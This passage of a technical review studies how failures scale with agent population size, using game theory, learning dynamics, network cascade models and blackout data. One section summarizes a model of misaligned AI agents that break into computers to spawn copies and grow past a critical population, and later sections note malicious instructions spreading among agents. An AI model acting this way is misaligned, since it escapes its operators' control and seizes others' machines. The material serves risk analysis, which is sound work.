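If the cost of volunteering is half the benefit to each agent (c/b = 0.5), the chance of failure is 0.25 for 2 agents, 0.40 for 4 and 0.46 for 10. Larger groups fail more often, even though they contain more potential volunteers, because each agent's chance of volunteering falls from 50% to 21% and then 7%. But the chance of failure never exceeds c/b. The expected number of agents left without the benefit rises from 0.5 in a group of 2 to 4.6 in a group of 10, which is growth proportional to group size raised to the power of about 1.4. Between 10 and 100 agents, the exponent is 1.03.

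Early growth can be much steeper when c/b is small. If c/b is 0.01, two agents both fail to act once in 10,000 times, and ten agents all fail to act about 60 times in 10,000. Failures are therefore about 60 times as common with five times as many agents. As more agents are added, the chance of failure rises slowly towards its ceiling of 1%. Tests on pairs and small teams would show the steep rise but miss the levelling off.

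In this equilibrium, each agent's average payoff is b − c at every group size, the same as if it always volunteered. The best outcome is for one agent to give up c and all n to receive b. Compared with that, the group loses an average of c(n − 1) in total, which is c for 2 agents, 9c for 10 and 99c for 100. The loss therefore grows faster than the group at first and then almost in proportion to it, whatever the value of c/b.

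The ceiling c/b can change. Archetti's *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes that a group can make success more likely by making failure more damaging. In Diekmann's game, more damaging failure means a larger b and so a lower c/b. A larger group could have the same effect if the failure of a shared service harms each agent more when more agents depend on it. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite theoretical and empirical work in which larger groups do better at collective action.

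The equilibrium also assumes that the agents cannot choose one agent to volunteer. The game has n other equilibria, one for each agent, in which that agent always volunteers and the rest never do. The task then always gets done, however many agents there are. The agents can settle on one of these equilibria by following a rule they all know, such as that the agent with the lowest identification number files the report. Copies of one model with identical prompts would need such a label, or a random draw, to tell themselves apart. Otherwise they might all reason the same way and either all file a report or all wait.

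## Evolution and learning in large populations

Equilibrium analysis shows which patterns of behaviour can last once agents have settled into them. In practice, agents (or the people who configure them) may copy what worked for others, a process studied in evolutionary game theory, or adjust by trial and error, which is covered by the theory of learning in games. Both fields study whether a population settles and where it ends up from a given starting point.

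### Copying what pays

The standard model of copying is the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Let x be the share of a very large population that contributes to the public good, and let agents meet in random groups of n. Contributors and defectors gain equally, on average, from what the others put in. A contributor also gets r/n back from its own contribution, which costs it 1. The share of contributors therefore changes as

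dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/n − 1).

Contributing spreads to everyone if r is above n and dies out if r is below n. The switch is abrupt and happens at the same critical group size, n = r, as in the one-round game. The equation does not include the population size, N, which is assumed only to be large enough that luck doesn't matter.

Larger groups speed up the collapse, but only by a limited amount. Suppose r is 2 and 99% of agents contribute at first. The contributing share falls to 1% after 18 units of time in groups of 4 and after 9.5 in groups of 64, and it never takes less than 9.2 at any group size. If r/n stays fixed instead of r, group size does not affect the speed.

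Repetition gives cooperation a better chance, because agents can respond to what others did. Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, studied reciprocators that contribute in the first round and afterwards only if enough other members contributed in the round before. The strictest reciprocators require everyone else to have contributed. When they are rare, they almost never find themselves in a group made up entirely of their own kind. If they make up 1% of the population, the chance that all the other members of a reciprocator's group are also reciprocators is 1 in a million for groups of 4 and 1 in 10^126 for groups of 64.

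Reciprocity therefore spreads only if a large enough share of the population already reciprocates. With r = 2 and δ = 0.9, that share is 38% in groups of 4 and 96.5% in groups of 64. These thresholds equal the probabilities that made contributing worthwhile under permanent retaliation.

More tolerant reciprocators can spread from a smaller initial share of the population. But if they tolerate one defector per group, a lone defector goes unpunished and earns more than they do, so defectors can always invade. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. This effect depends on the size of each group, n, so adding more groups of 4 leaves the tipping point at 38%.

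As with the maple syrup cartel, punishing individuals changes the result. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, start from the finding that altruistic cooperation among non-relatives is stable only in small groups. They show that agents who punish defectors at a loss to themselves can sustain cooperation in much larger groups. Contributing always lowers an agent's payoff, but punishing lowers it only when there are defectors to punish. Once defectors are rare, punishers do almost as well as other contributors, and competition between groups can outweigh the small difference.

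### Sudden outbreaks

Glance and Huberman (1993), in *The Outbreak of Cooperation*, gave agents some foresight. Their agents reconsider their choices at random moments and expect others to follow their example, though an agent expects less influence in a larger group. Let h be the number of times an agent reconsiders within the period it plans for. In the notation of the public-goods game, contributing is worthwhile if the share of members already contributing is above

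(n − r)/(h(r − 1)).

With r = 2 and h = 50, this share is 4% in a group of 4, 36% in a group of 20 and 96% in a group of 50. Above 52 members it exceeds 100%, so cooperation cannot last. This limit is a true critical group size, but only if r stays fixed. If r/n stays at 0.5 instead, the required share falls from 4% in a group of 4 towards 2% in very large groups, and group size has no upper limit.

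The sudden outbreaks come from imperfect information. Agents sometimes misjudge how many others are contributing, so the number of contributors fluctuates. Over a range of group sizes, widespread cooperation and widespread defection are both self-sustaining, and the group stays in one state until a large enough fluctuation pushes it past the threshold between them. It then switches quickly. The average time before a switch grows exponentially with group size, because random errors cancel out better in a large group.

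Within that range, sudden collapses therefore become rarer as groups grow. A long quiet period can be misleading, however, because a large group can cooperate for a long time in a state it cannot sustain indefinitely. In *The Dynamics of Social Dilemmas* (1994), Glance and Huberman add that in an organisation divided into small units, a change can begin in one unit and spread to the others in steps.

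### Neighbours and risk

The replicator equation is a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the population average rather than to particular agents. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) instead places agents on a square grid. Each agent plays with its four nearest neighbours, so n is always 5, while the grids hold between 160,000 and 4 million agents. From time to time an agent compares its score with a random neighbour's, and usually copies the neighbour if it did better.

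Contributors can survive on the grid by forming clusters in which they mostly benefit one another. They die out when r falls below 4.526, compared with 5 in the replicator equation. Just above 4.526, their share grows in proportion to (r − 4.526)^0.55, so it starts from zero but climbs steeply. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, driven by r. A larger grid makes the transition sharper but does not change the value of r at which it occurs.

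Szabó and Hauert also let agents stay out of the game for a fixed income of 1. Everyone stays out if r is below 2. Between 2 and about 4.6, contributors, defectors and abstainers coexist and replace one another in waves across the grid, because defectors exploit contributors, abstainers do better than defectors, and contributors do better than abstainers once defectors are scarce. Above that range, abstainers disappear. With the option to stay out, some agents therefore still contribute at values of r where everyone would otherwise defect.

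N does matter when r is only a little above 2. Defectors are then so rare that a small grid can lose all of them by chance, leaving only contributors, whereas defectors survive on large grids. A test with few agents could therefore end in full cooperation even though the same rules and incentives could produce lasting defection in a large population.

Many real dilemmas are about avoiding a loss. In the collective-risk game, a group removes the danger by contributing enough to reach a target. If it misses the target, its members may lose what they have. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* describes the game in its usual form, which has several rounds. *Risk of Collective Failure Provides an Escape from the Tragedy of the Commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) combines a one-round version with the replicator equation.

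In their model, the target is a number of contributors, M. An agent's contribution makes a difference only if exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute. Contributing therefore pays if

risk × (chance that exactly M − 1 others contribute) > cost,

where the risk is the probability of losing everything after a miss, and the cost is a share of what the agent owns. The risk and the group size enter this condition together. Suppose the target is half the group and contributing costs 10% of an agent's wealth. The chance of being the decisive contributor is at most 44% in a group of 4, 10% in a group of 64 and 5% in a group of 256. Contributing can then pay in a group of 4 if the risk is above about 23%. A group of 64 needs near-certain ruin, and in a group of 256 no risk is high enough.

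For such half-group targets, the largest group that can sustain contributions has about 0.64 × (risk/cost)² members. At a cost of 0.1, lowering the risk from 100% to 50% reduces this size from about 64 to 16. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements in small groups are more likely to succeed than one agreement covering most of the population. In this model, a large population (N) does no harm as long as the groups (n) stay small.

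The risk is usually fixed in such models, although *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that perceived risk should change as the parties act. Other versions have thresholds in different quantities. In Chen and Perc (2014), *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility*, cooperation breaks down when either the initial stock of common resources or the amount cooperators contribute exceeds a critical value.

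### Learning that never settles

The idea that chaos becomes the norm as players are added rests largely on *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018). It studies randomly generated games in which each of n players has many possible actions, and every combination of actions gives each player a fixed payoff, drawn at random. The players keep a score for each action, based on what it would have earned in the past, and choose high-scoring actions more often.

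Two forces compete in this process. Forgetting old results pulls players back towards choosing evenly among their actions, and sensitivity to scores pulls them towards whatever seems best at the moment. Let m be the rate of forgetting divided by the sensitivity. For unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues calculate that learning settles on a single stable outcome if

m > √(e(n − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. The boundary is 1.6 for 2 players, 3.3 for 5 and 52 for 1,001. At a fixed m of 10, learning settles with up to 37 players and not with 38. Past the boundary, players with opposed interests mostly behave chaotically, while those with aligned interests end up in one of several stable outcomes, depending on where they started.

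This critical number of players rests on the unusual assumption that agents become more sensitive as players are added. Sanders and colleagues scale up the sensitivity because the differences between an agent's average payoffs shrink when more players choose among many actions. With ten actions each, every added player multiplies the sensitivity by about 3.2. If sensitivity instead stays the same, the same formula implies that adding players makes the stable outcome easier to reach. The simulations cover only 2 to 5 players because the payoff tables for larger games are too big, with 10 players and 10 actions each requiring 100 billion numbers.

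Chaos and failure are also distinct. Universal defection in the one-round public-goods game is a failure, but it is stable. In the chaotic simulations, payoffs alternate between calm and volatile periods, and whether anyone is worse off depends on the game.

Every player in these random games affects every other, so n and N are the same number. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) separate them by placing agents on a network where each plays two-player games only with its neighbours, in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*. The agents use Q-learning, a common method that updates an estimate of each action's value from experience. An exploration rate, T, sets how often they try actions that look inferior.

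Hussain and colleagues prove that learning converges to a unique equilibrium if the exploration rate T exceeds half the interaction strength between two neighbours, multiplied by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. In one of their test games the interaction strength is 2, so T must exceed the number of neighbours. On a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, T > 2 is enough for 15 agents or for a million. If every agent is connected to every other, the guarantee requires T > 14 for 15 agents and T > 999 for 1,000. In simulations, the exploration needed also stayed constant on the ring and grew linearly with the number of agents in the fully connected network.

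Agents that explore a lot often choose worse actions on purpose, and the equilibrium they reach can be further from the one fully rational players would reach. The theorem adds up an agent's payoffs across its neighbours, so an agent with 999 contacts has far more at stake than one with two. If each agent's total stakes stayed fixed and were spread over more contacts, the exploration the theorem requires would no longer rise with the number of contacts.

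*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to random networks and shows that the average number of contacts per agent largely determines whether learning converges. In one game, an exploration rate of 2 was enough for learning to converge with more than 150 agents when each pair had a 5% chance of being linked, or about 7 contacts per agent. When that chance was 75%, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents, each with about 18 contacts.

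Their guarantee still depends on N, but only through its logarithm once the average number of contacts is fixed. Suppose agents have 10 contacts on average, any two neighbours interact with a strength of 1, and the guarantee must hold with 99% probability. Then a thousand agents need an exploration rate of about 34, and a million need about 42. The finding that more players bring instability is therefore mostly about contacts per agent. As with counting pairs, the growth largely disappears when each agent deals with a limited number of others.

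### Thresholds in population size itself

In some models, behavior changes once the total number of agents passes a critical value. One example is routing games, in which agents choose between paths that slow down as more agents use them. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves that as total demand rises, learning agents stop settling on a stable split. They first alternate between two patterns, and if the equilibrium split is uneven, their behavior eventually becomes chaotic. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) finds chaos for a wider family of learning rules, again as demand rises while the paths and learning rate stay fixed.

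Suppose agents repeatedly choose between two identical servers. Each agent adds 0.01 seconds to the delay for everyone on its server, and all agents see both delays. For every second by which a server was slower, the odds that an agent chooses it next time fall by a third. With fewer than 1,000 agents, the load settles at an even split. Above that number, so many agents leave the slower server at once that the other becomes even slower than the first one was. With 2,000 agents, about 98% crowd onto one server, then onto the other, and the average delay is 19 seconds instead of the 10 that an even split would give.

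Total delay rises from 5,000 seconds for 1,000 evenly split agents to about 38,000 for 2,000, an exponent of nearly 3. Crowding alone would give an exponent of 2, because the two servers handle twice the load, and the swings account for the rest. But the threshold exists only because capacity and learning speed stay fixed. If capacity grows with the number of agents, or if agents react more cautiously in proportion, N can rise without limit and never cross it. Variety among the agents does not necessarily help. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove that learning can become chaotic and leave every agent worse off, even in a large and diverse population whose interests strongly align.

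The October 2026 model in *Ecology of AI Agents* has the most direct threshold in N. Its authors, Crawley and Tanaka, consider misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to start more agents, so the failure is the growth of the population itself. In each period of length τ, the agents make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents per existing agent on average, and a share μ of the existing agents is lost to shutdowns and exhausted budgets in every period. The population changes as

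τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ],

so it grows when p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks when p(N) is below. If agents work separately, each agent's chance of success doesn't depend on N. Such a population grows or shrinks at any size, and there is no critical number.

To get a threshold, Crawley and Tanaka assume that agents divide up a search for a way in and share what they find. If N₀ agents have been tested and succeed with probability p₀, a larger group succeeds with probability

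p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g),

where g measures how much collaboration helps. The critical population is then

N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and g is 0.035, which makes the critical population about 463. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a population of 100 shrinks by 4.4% per period on average, while one of 1,000 grows by 2.1%. The long-run outcome changes abruptly at the critical population, although the growth rate passes smoothly through zero.

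The threshold is extremely sensitive to the inputs. If growth requires a 30% chance of success instead of 20%, the threshold rises from 463 agents to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka also fitted g to published results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark in which agents write working attacks on known software flaws. The fitted values range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold is about 1,800 agents at the lowest value and 88 at the highest. Each fit uses only three team sizes, and the benchmark does not test whether agents can start new agents.

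The equation also describes an average over many possible histories. With the numbers above, a population grows by 80% after a success and shrinks by 20% after a failure. At 1,000 agents, there are about 3.5 failures for every success, but one success makes up for only 2.6 failures. A few very lucky histories raise the average, but the typical population shrinks. The typical population grows only if it has at least about 7,800 agents. If the gains and losses in each period are a tenth as large, that minimum falls to about 615, much closer to the threshold in the equation.

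Whether there is a threshold depends most on the assumption that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to N. This makes sense if one discovery lets every agent start copies in parallel and there are always more computers to take. If a success instead yields a fixed number of machines, additions per agent eventually fall as the population grows, and growth has a ceiling. Losses could also rise with N, since defenders may notice a large population more easily.

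Crawley and Tanaka consider several limits on collaboration. If a shared communication channel becomes a bottleneck, the threshold in their example moves to about 550, and it disappears if g is below 0.026. If crowding makes large groups less effective, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,610 agents. The model therefore gives a coherent reason to expect a critical N among agents that collaborate and can add to their own numbers. Whether real agents have one depends on how p, κ and μ change with population size, and the published cyber results cover teams of at most 16 agents.

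## Cascade models on networks

Failures can also spread directly from one agent to another. For example, an agent that accepts a corrupted file may pass it to the agents it works with, and some of them may pass it on again. A sequence in which each failure can trigger others is called a cascade. How far a cascade spreads depends mainly on the branching ratio, R, the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers.

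If R is 0.5, the first failure triggers half a failure on average, that half triggers a quarter, and so on. The average total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R),

which is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. As long as R is well below 1, a cascade among a million agents is on average no larger than one among ten thousand.

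When R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and a cascade ends only by chance or because it runs out of agents. Most cascades end by chance when R is just above 1. *Solution of an infection model near threshold* gives the probability that one initial case grows into a large outbreak in the standard epidemic model as 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.1 this is 9%, and such an outbreak reaches about 18% of the population. If engineers deliberately break five agents, one at a time, in a system with R = 1.1, there is a 62% chance that none of the five failures grows into a large cascade.

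### Three exponents

Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of failing by itself, and each such failure starts a separate cascade. The number of cascades is then proportional to the number of agents, N. The total number of agent failures is the number of cascades times their average size, so if the average size grows as N^a, total failures grow as N^(1+a).

In the simplest network to analyze, every pair of agents has the same chance of being linked, and a failure spreads across every link. A cascade then takes down the first agent's whole cluster, meaning all the agents it can reach through a chain of links. Let N be the number of agents and R the average number of links per agent. In *Susceptibility in subcritical random graphs*, Janson and Luczak (2008) proved that the average size of a random agent's cluster is close to 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. They also described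 what happens at and above 1. At R = 1, the average grows as N^(1/3). Above 1, one giant cluster contains a fixed share s of all agents. A random agent has probability s of belonging to the giant cluster, in which case its failure takes down sN agents, so the average cascade is s²N. At R = 2, s is about 80%, and the average cascade is about 0.635N.

| Branching ratio, held fixed as N grows | Average cascade | Growth in total failures from 1,000 to 10,000 agents | Scaling exponent |
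|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.5 | 2 agents at any N | 10-fold | 1 |
| R = 1 | Grows as N^(1/3) | About 22-fold | 4/3 |
| R = 2 | 0.635N | 100-fold | 2 |

The middle exponent comes from an epidemic model in Ben-Naim and Krapivsky's *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*. At R = 1 most outbreaks are tiny, but large ones are common enough to dominate the average. As an outbreak grows, it leaves fewer individuals who can still catch the disease, which pushes the effective R below 1. The outbreak therefore dies out by the time it has reached roughly N^(2/3) individuals, and the average size grows as the square root of that, N^(1/3). Simulations of populations from a thousand to a billion gave a fitted exponent of 0.334.

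This behaviour occurs only in a narrow range of R, whose width shrinks as N^(−1/3). The range is roughly 0.9 to 1.1 for 1,000 agents and about 0.99 to 1.01 for a million. If individuals can catch the disease again within one outbreak, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky find that the average grows as N^(1/2), which would make the exponent for total failures 1.5.

All three exponents assume that agents recover between cascades, so an agent that fails several times in a month is counted each time. At R = 2, one initial failure among 1,000 agents leads to 635 failures on average, and ten among 10,000 lead to 63,500. If nobody repairs the agents until the end of the month, later cascades mostly hit agents that are already down. The expected number of agents down is then 635 in the first case and about 7,970 in the second, which gives an exponent of 1.1.

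The exponent also depends on whether one counts large cascades or failed agents. At R = 2, 80% of initial failures set off a large cascade at any population size, so the number of large cascades grows linearly while the number of agent failures grows quadratically. The worst possible cascade is the size of the largest cluster, which grows as the logarithm of N below the threshold, as N^(2/3) at the threshold and in proportion to N above it, according to *The probability of unusually large components in the near-critical Erdős-Rényi graph* (2016).

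Capping the number of contacts per agent is enough to make failures grow linearly when counting pairs, but not in a cascade model. Even if agents average two contacts each, failures grow with an exponent of 2 when they cross every link and the whole population belongs to one network. Splitting the population into separate networks restores linear growth. At R = 2, ten separate networks of 1,000 agents together have 6,350 failures a month, a tenth as many as a single network of 10,000.

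### When R rises with N

Failures grow much more steeply if R increases with the number of agents. On the simple random network, R stays fixed only if the chance of a link between two given agents shrinks as 1/N. If that chance instead stays at 0.1%, R is N/1,000. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of an initial failure, 500 agents then have about one failure a month, and 2,000 agents have about 2,540. The growth exponent between those two sizes, which lie on either side of the threshold at 1,000 agents, is 5.7. Between 2,000 and 20,000 agents the exponent falls to 2.2, because most agents are already in the giant cluster.

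Agents in real networks vary more in their number of contacts than agents in this one. *Susceptibility of random graphs with given vertex degrees* (2009) shows that, under weak assumptions, the branching calculation still gives the right average cluster size when the number of contacts varies. But highly connected agents have a disproportionate effect, because a failure that follows a random link is more likely to reach an agent with many links. If every agent has four contacts and a failure crosses a link 20% of the time, each newly failed agent can infect three other contacts, so R is 0.6. If instead 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have twenty, the average number of contacts falls slightly to 3.8, but R rises to 2.1.

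The extreme case is one supervisor connected to all the workers, a common design for agent teams. The average number of contacts per agent is always below two. If a failure has a 10% chance of crossing each link, a failure that starts with one worker has a 10% chance of reaching the supervisor, and from there it spreads to a tenth of the other workers on average. The average cascade is about 11 agents in a system of 1,000 and 101 in a system of 10,000. Total failures then grow with an exponent close to 2, so failures can grow faster than the number of agents even when the average number of contacts is low, if one agent's contacts keep increasing with N.

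### When one failed neighbour is not enough

In the models so far, each contact with a failed agent carries a separate chance of failure. Many agents respond instead to the proportion of others doing something. For example, an agent may adopt the answer that most of its partners give. Watts (2002) studied this kind of spread in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Each agent has k neighbours and a threshold φ. It switches from "off" to "on" when at least a share φ of its neighbours are on, and then stays on. At first all agents are off, and then one switches on.

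In a large sparse network, the first agent's neighbours are rarely connected to each other, so at first each has only one neighbour that is on. An agent with k neighbours then turns on only if 1/k is at least φ. Watts calls agents that meet this condition vulnerable. With a threshold of 18%, only agents with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable.

A cascade can become global, which in this model means reaching a fixed share of even an infinite network, only if vulnerable agents form a connected cluster running through the whole network. Let p_k be the share of agents with k neighbours, ρ_k the chance that such an agent is vulnerable, and z the average number of neighbours. Following a random link leads to an agent with k neighbours with probability kp_k/z. If that agent is vulnerable, it switches on and exposes its other k − 1 neighbours. The branching ratio is therefore

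R = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k,

summed over all values of k, and Watts's cascade condition is that R exceeds 1.

More neighbours raise k(k − 1) but lower ρ_k, so R rises and then falls. With randomly placed links and a threshold of 18%, R is 0.98 when agents have one neighbour on average, 1.9 with three, 1.3 with five, 0.91 with six and 0.10 with ten. Global cascades can therefore start from a single agent only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8. Sparser networks are too fragmented for a cascade to spread, and in denser ones a single failed neighbour is usually too small a share of an agent's neighbours to make it fail.

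This condition doesn't include N either, but N matters if the number of neighbours depends on it. Suppose each pair of agents has a 1% chance of a link. Populations of roughly 100 to 580 agents are then prone to cascades. A population of 300 falls in this range, with about three neighbours per agent, while a population of 1,000 has about ten and resists cascades. Measuring failures at 50 and 300 agents would therefore give a steep growth exponent that could not be extended to 1,000.

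At the sparse edge of the range, cascades come in all sizes, and larger ones are steadily rarer. Near the dense edge, almost every cascade stops immediately, so the system can look very stable until a rare one spreads to nearly the entire network. In one of Watts's simulations, with 1,000 agents and an average of 6.14 neighbours, such a cascade occurred once in 1,000 trials.

That average is slightly above the theoretical limit of 5.8, which is exact only for infinite networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) explains how a cascade can spread across a finite network. Two agents that have switched on may together switch on a shared neighbour that neither could switch on alone, and that neighbour may carry the cascade into another vulnerable cluster.

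Dense networks resist only small disturbances. If each agent fails once 18% of its neighbours have failed, and a common cause makes 20% of the agents fail at once, most agents with hundreds of neighbours will pass that threshold and fail too.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple contagion, in which one contact can be enough, from complex contagion, which requires confirmation from several sources. A malicious instruction that an agent obeys on first reading would spread as a simple contagion, while a false claim that an agent accepts only after hearing it from two others would spread as a complex one. Extra contacts make it easier for a simple contagion to spread and harder for a complex one. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that a simple contagion spreads widely when its transmission rate is above 1/k, where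 k is the number of contacts per node, whereas in the threshold model the threshold has to be below 1/k.

The link between population size and failure is much weaker when an agent fails only after at least two of its contacts have failed. If each agent has five randomly chosen contacts, ten initial failures among 1,000 agents cause about one more failure in the next step. Among 10,000 agents, ten initial failures cause an average of about 0.1 more, because the failed agents are less likely to share a contact. If 1% of agents fail initially at both sizes, the next step adds about one failure among 1,000 agents and ten among 10,000, so failures grow linearly with population size. Risk rises more steeply with the share of agents that fail initially. Raising that share from 1% to 10% raises an agent's chance of having at least two failed contacts from 0.1% to 8%.

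Long ties, which connect distant parts of a network, speed up simple contagions, where a single exposure is enough to spread the behaviour. Centola and Macy found that long ties can slow complex contagions, which need several exposures and so depend on wide bridges, where several links join the same two neighbourhoods. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that long ties also speed up threshold contagions if agents occasionally switch on below their threshold. Language-model agents make some choices at random, so the noisy model probably describes them better, although this depends on how often one exposure is enough to switch an agent on.

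### Many small influences at once

A system can also become unstable when all its parts constantly push on one another, without any part failing first. The ecologist Robert May asked in 1972 whether a large complex system will be stable. In May's model each of S species returns to its usual level after a disturbance if left alone. Each pair interacts with probability C, and the effects of one species on another are random numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. In the notation of the Allesina Lab, a theoretical-ecology group, the system is almost surely stable if

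σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if the left side is above 1. With σ = 0.1 and C = 0.5, the left side is 0.71 for 100 species, reaches 1 at 200 and is 1.41 for 400. Beyond about 200 species, small disturbances grow instead of dying away.

Applied to agents, this result gives a sharp critical population size only if the average number of others that affect each agent, SC, grows with the population. If C stays at 0.5, each agent responds to about 100 others in a population of 200 and about 1,000 in a population of 2,000. If each agent responds to 50 others instead, σ√(SC) is 0.71 whether there are 100 agents or a million, and there is no size threshold. There is still a limit of 100 contacts per agent, which rises if each contact has a weaker effect, reaching 400 if σ is halved.

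The assumption that effects are random also matters, because many large ecosystems exist that the condition would rule out. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* finds that predator-prey relations stabilise a system, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. Networks of tightly coupled predators and prey can be stable at any size. The nearest equivalent among agents would be pairs in which one agent amplifies an activity and the other restrains it, such as a buyer and a budget controller. *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2023) identifies a class of systems in which any sufficiently large and varied network is guaranteed to be stable. Adding agents can therefore remove stability, leave it unchanged or create it, depending on how the agents affect one another.

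May's condition also does not predict the rate of harm. An unstable system leaves its current state, but what follows could be a disaster or a harmless oscillation.

### Links that share losses

In the models so far, links only transmit trouble. Links between banks can also divide a loss into shares small enough that no other bank fails. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows when each effect dominates.

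In this model, n banks owe money to one another and to outside creditors, such as depositors, who get paid first. Suppose each bank earns $100 million and owes depositors $99 million, leaving it $1 million to spare, and one bank then suffers a loss. If the debts between banks are large enough, and a bank that runs short recovers nothing by selling its long-term investments, the outcome depends on whether the loss exceeds the banks' combined spare money, which is $1 million times n.

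With 20 banks, the limit is $20 million. If every bank has lent equally to every other, a loss of $15 million brings down only the bank that suffered it, because the others share the rest, but a loss of $21 million brings down all 20. The fully connected network switches from the most stable arrangement to one of the least stable as the loss passes $20 million. A ring, in which each bank has a single creditor, is among the least stable whether the loss is above or below the limit.

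Splitting the banks into two barely connected groups of ten reverses the pattern. If one bank loses $15 million, the loss exceeds the $10 million its group can spare and all ten banks in the group fail, whereas only one would fail under full connection. But if the bank loses $21 million, the failures still stop at ten, and its depositors bear much of the remaining loss. Whether separating agents into barely connected groups reduces failures likewise depends on the size of the typical shock relative to the system's spare capacity.

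Adding banks makes this system safer against a loss of a given size. A $21 million loss brings down all 20 banks in a 20-bank system but only one bank in a 40-bank system. If several banks suffer losses at once, the limit per loss is the total spare money divided by the number of banks hit. When 5% of banks are hit, that limit is $20 million for any number of banks, n. Above it all n banks fail, so the number of failures jumps abruptly as the losses grow but rises only linearly with the number of banks. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the change is more gradual if banks can raise some money by selling part of their investments.

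### What blackouts show

Power grids provide decades of records on cascading failures. When one line fails, its power flows through other lines and may overload them. In August 2003, such a cascade cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collects figures from several countries on how often blackouts of each size occur. The frequency falls roughly as a power of size, with an exponent of −1.6 in Sweden and New Zealand, −1.7 in Norway, −1.8 to −1.9 in China, and −1.3 to −2 in North America. A branching process at R = 1 gives an exponent of −1.5. With that exponent, blackouts of at least ten times a given size are about a third as common as blackouts of at least that size, so the largest ones account for much of the total loss.

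Dobson and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model of 1,000 components, each of which fails when its load exceeds a limit. Each failure adds a small fixed load to every other component. At an average load of 60% of the limit, R is 0.5 and large cascades are extremely unlikely. At 80%, R is 1 and cascade sizes follow a power law. At 90%, R is 2 and there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail.

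They also offer a reason why real grids should sit near R = 1. A grid that rarely fails has capacity to spare, so its operators save money by loading it more heavily. When blackouts become frequent, engineers add capacity. These pressures push R towards 1 from both sides. If companies run their AI agents in the same way, adding tasks and connections until incidents force them to stop, the exponent of 4/3 may be more relevant than its narrow range suggests. This is speculation, and the blackout records don't confirm the explanation even for grids, because a rival theory, in which engineers place limited protective resources where they save the most, also produces a power law and can fit the North American data.

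Those records cover the sizes of blackouts in existing grids, so they do not show how blackouts change as a grid grows. In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) used simulations to test this. They built grids of 100 to 1,600 nodes with about three links per node and compared each with a set of separate 100-node grids that had the same total number of nodes. Demand grew over time, and the simulated engineers upgraded lines after each blackout.

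The connected grids had fewer blackouts because power could reach a shortage from more places. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand whether or not the grids were connected. But very large blackouts were more common in the connected grids, and the distribution of blackout sizes had a clear power-law tail by 1,600 nodes.

To weigh these effects, Carreras and colleagues assumed that larger blackouts last longer, so that a blackout's cost rises with the square of the power lost. The best size for a connected grid was 230 nodes if an overloaded line had a 7.5% chance of failing, and 1,895 nodes if it had a 0.9% chance. Beyond the best size, the advantage over separate grids shrinks and can eventually reverse. This result depends heavily on the assumption that cost rises with the square of the power lost. Connected grids have fewer blackouts of the same average size, so they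 lose less power in total. If cost were proportional to power lost, they would cost less than separate grids at every size tested.

### How long R can stay above 1

Cascades therefore make the number of agent failures grow super-linearly if R is at least 1 or if it rises with N. R may rise with N because agents gain contacts as the population grows, or because a few hubs serve everybody. It also rises with N if each failure adds a fixed load to every other agent, as in the blackout model. If a failed agent's work is instead divided among the rest, each of them receives less as N grows, and R can stay the same.

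R seems less likely to stay above 1 for long. At R = 2, with each agent failing on its own once in a thousand months, 10,000 agents would have about eight system-wide cascades a month. Their operators would presumably disconnect some agents or add checks well within a year. Dobson and colleagues treat a grid as fixed during any one blackout, because a blackout is over within a day while upgrades take much longer. Similarly, R for agents could stay above 1 until people find and repair a weakness.

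Suppose a new weakness gives R = 2 until engineers repair it, either after a month or after the first large cascade, whichever comes first. During that month, each agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a cascade. The figures below are for the simple random network.

| Agents (N) | Chance of a large cascade | Expected agents harmed | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 6 | – |
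| 10,000 | 7.7% | 610 | 2.0 |
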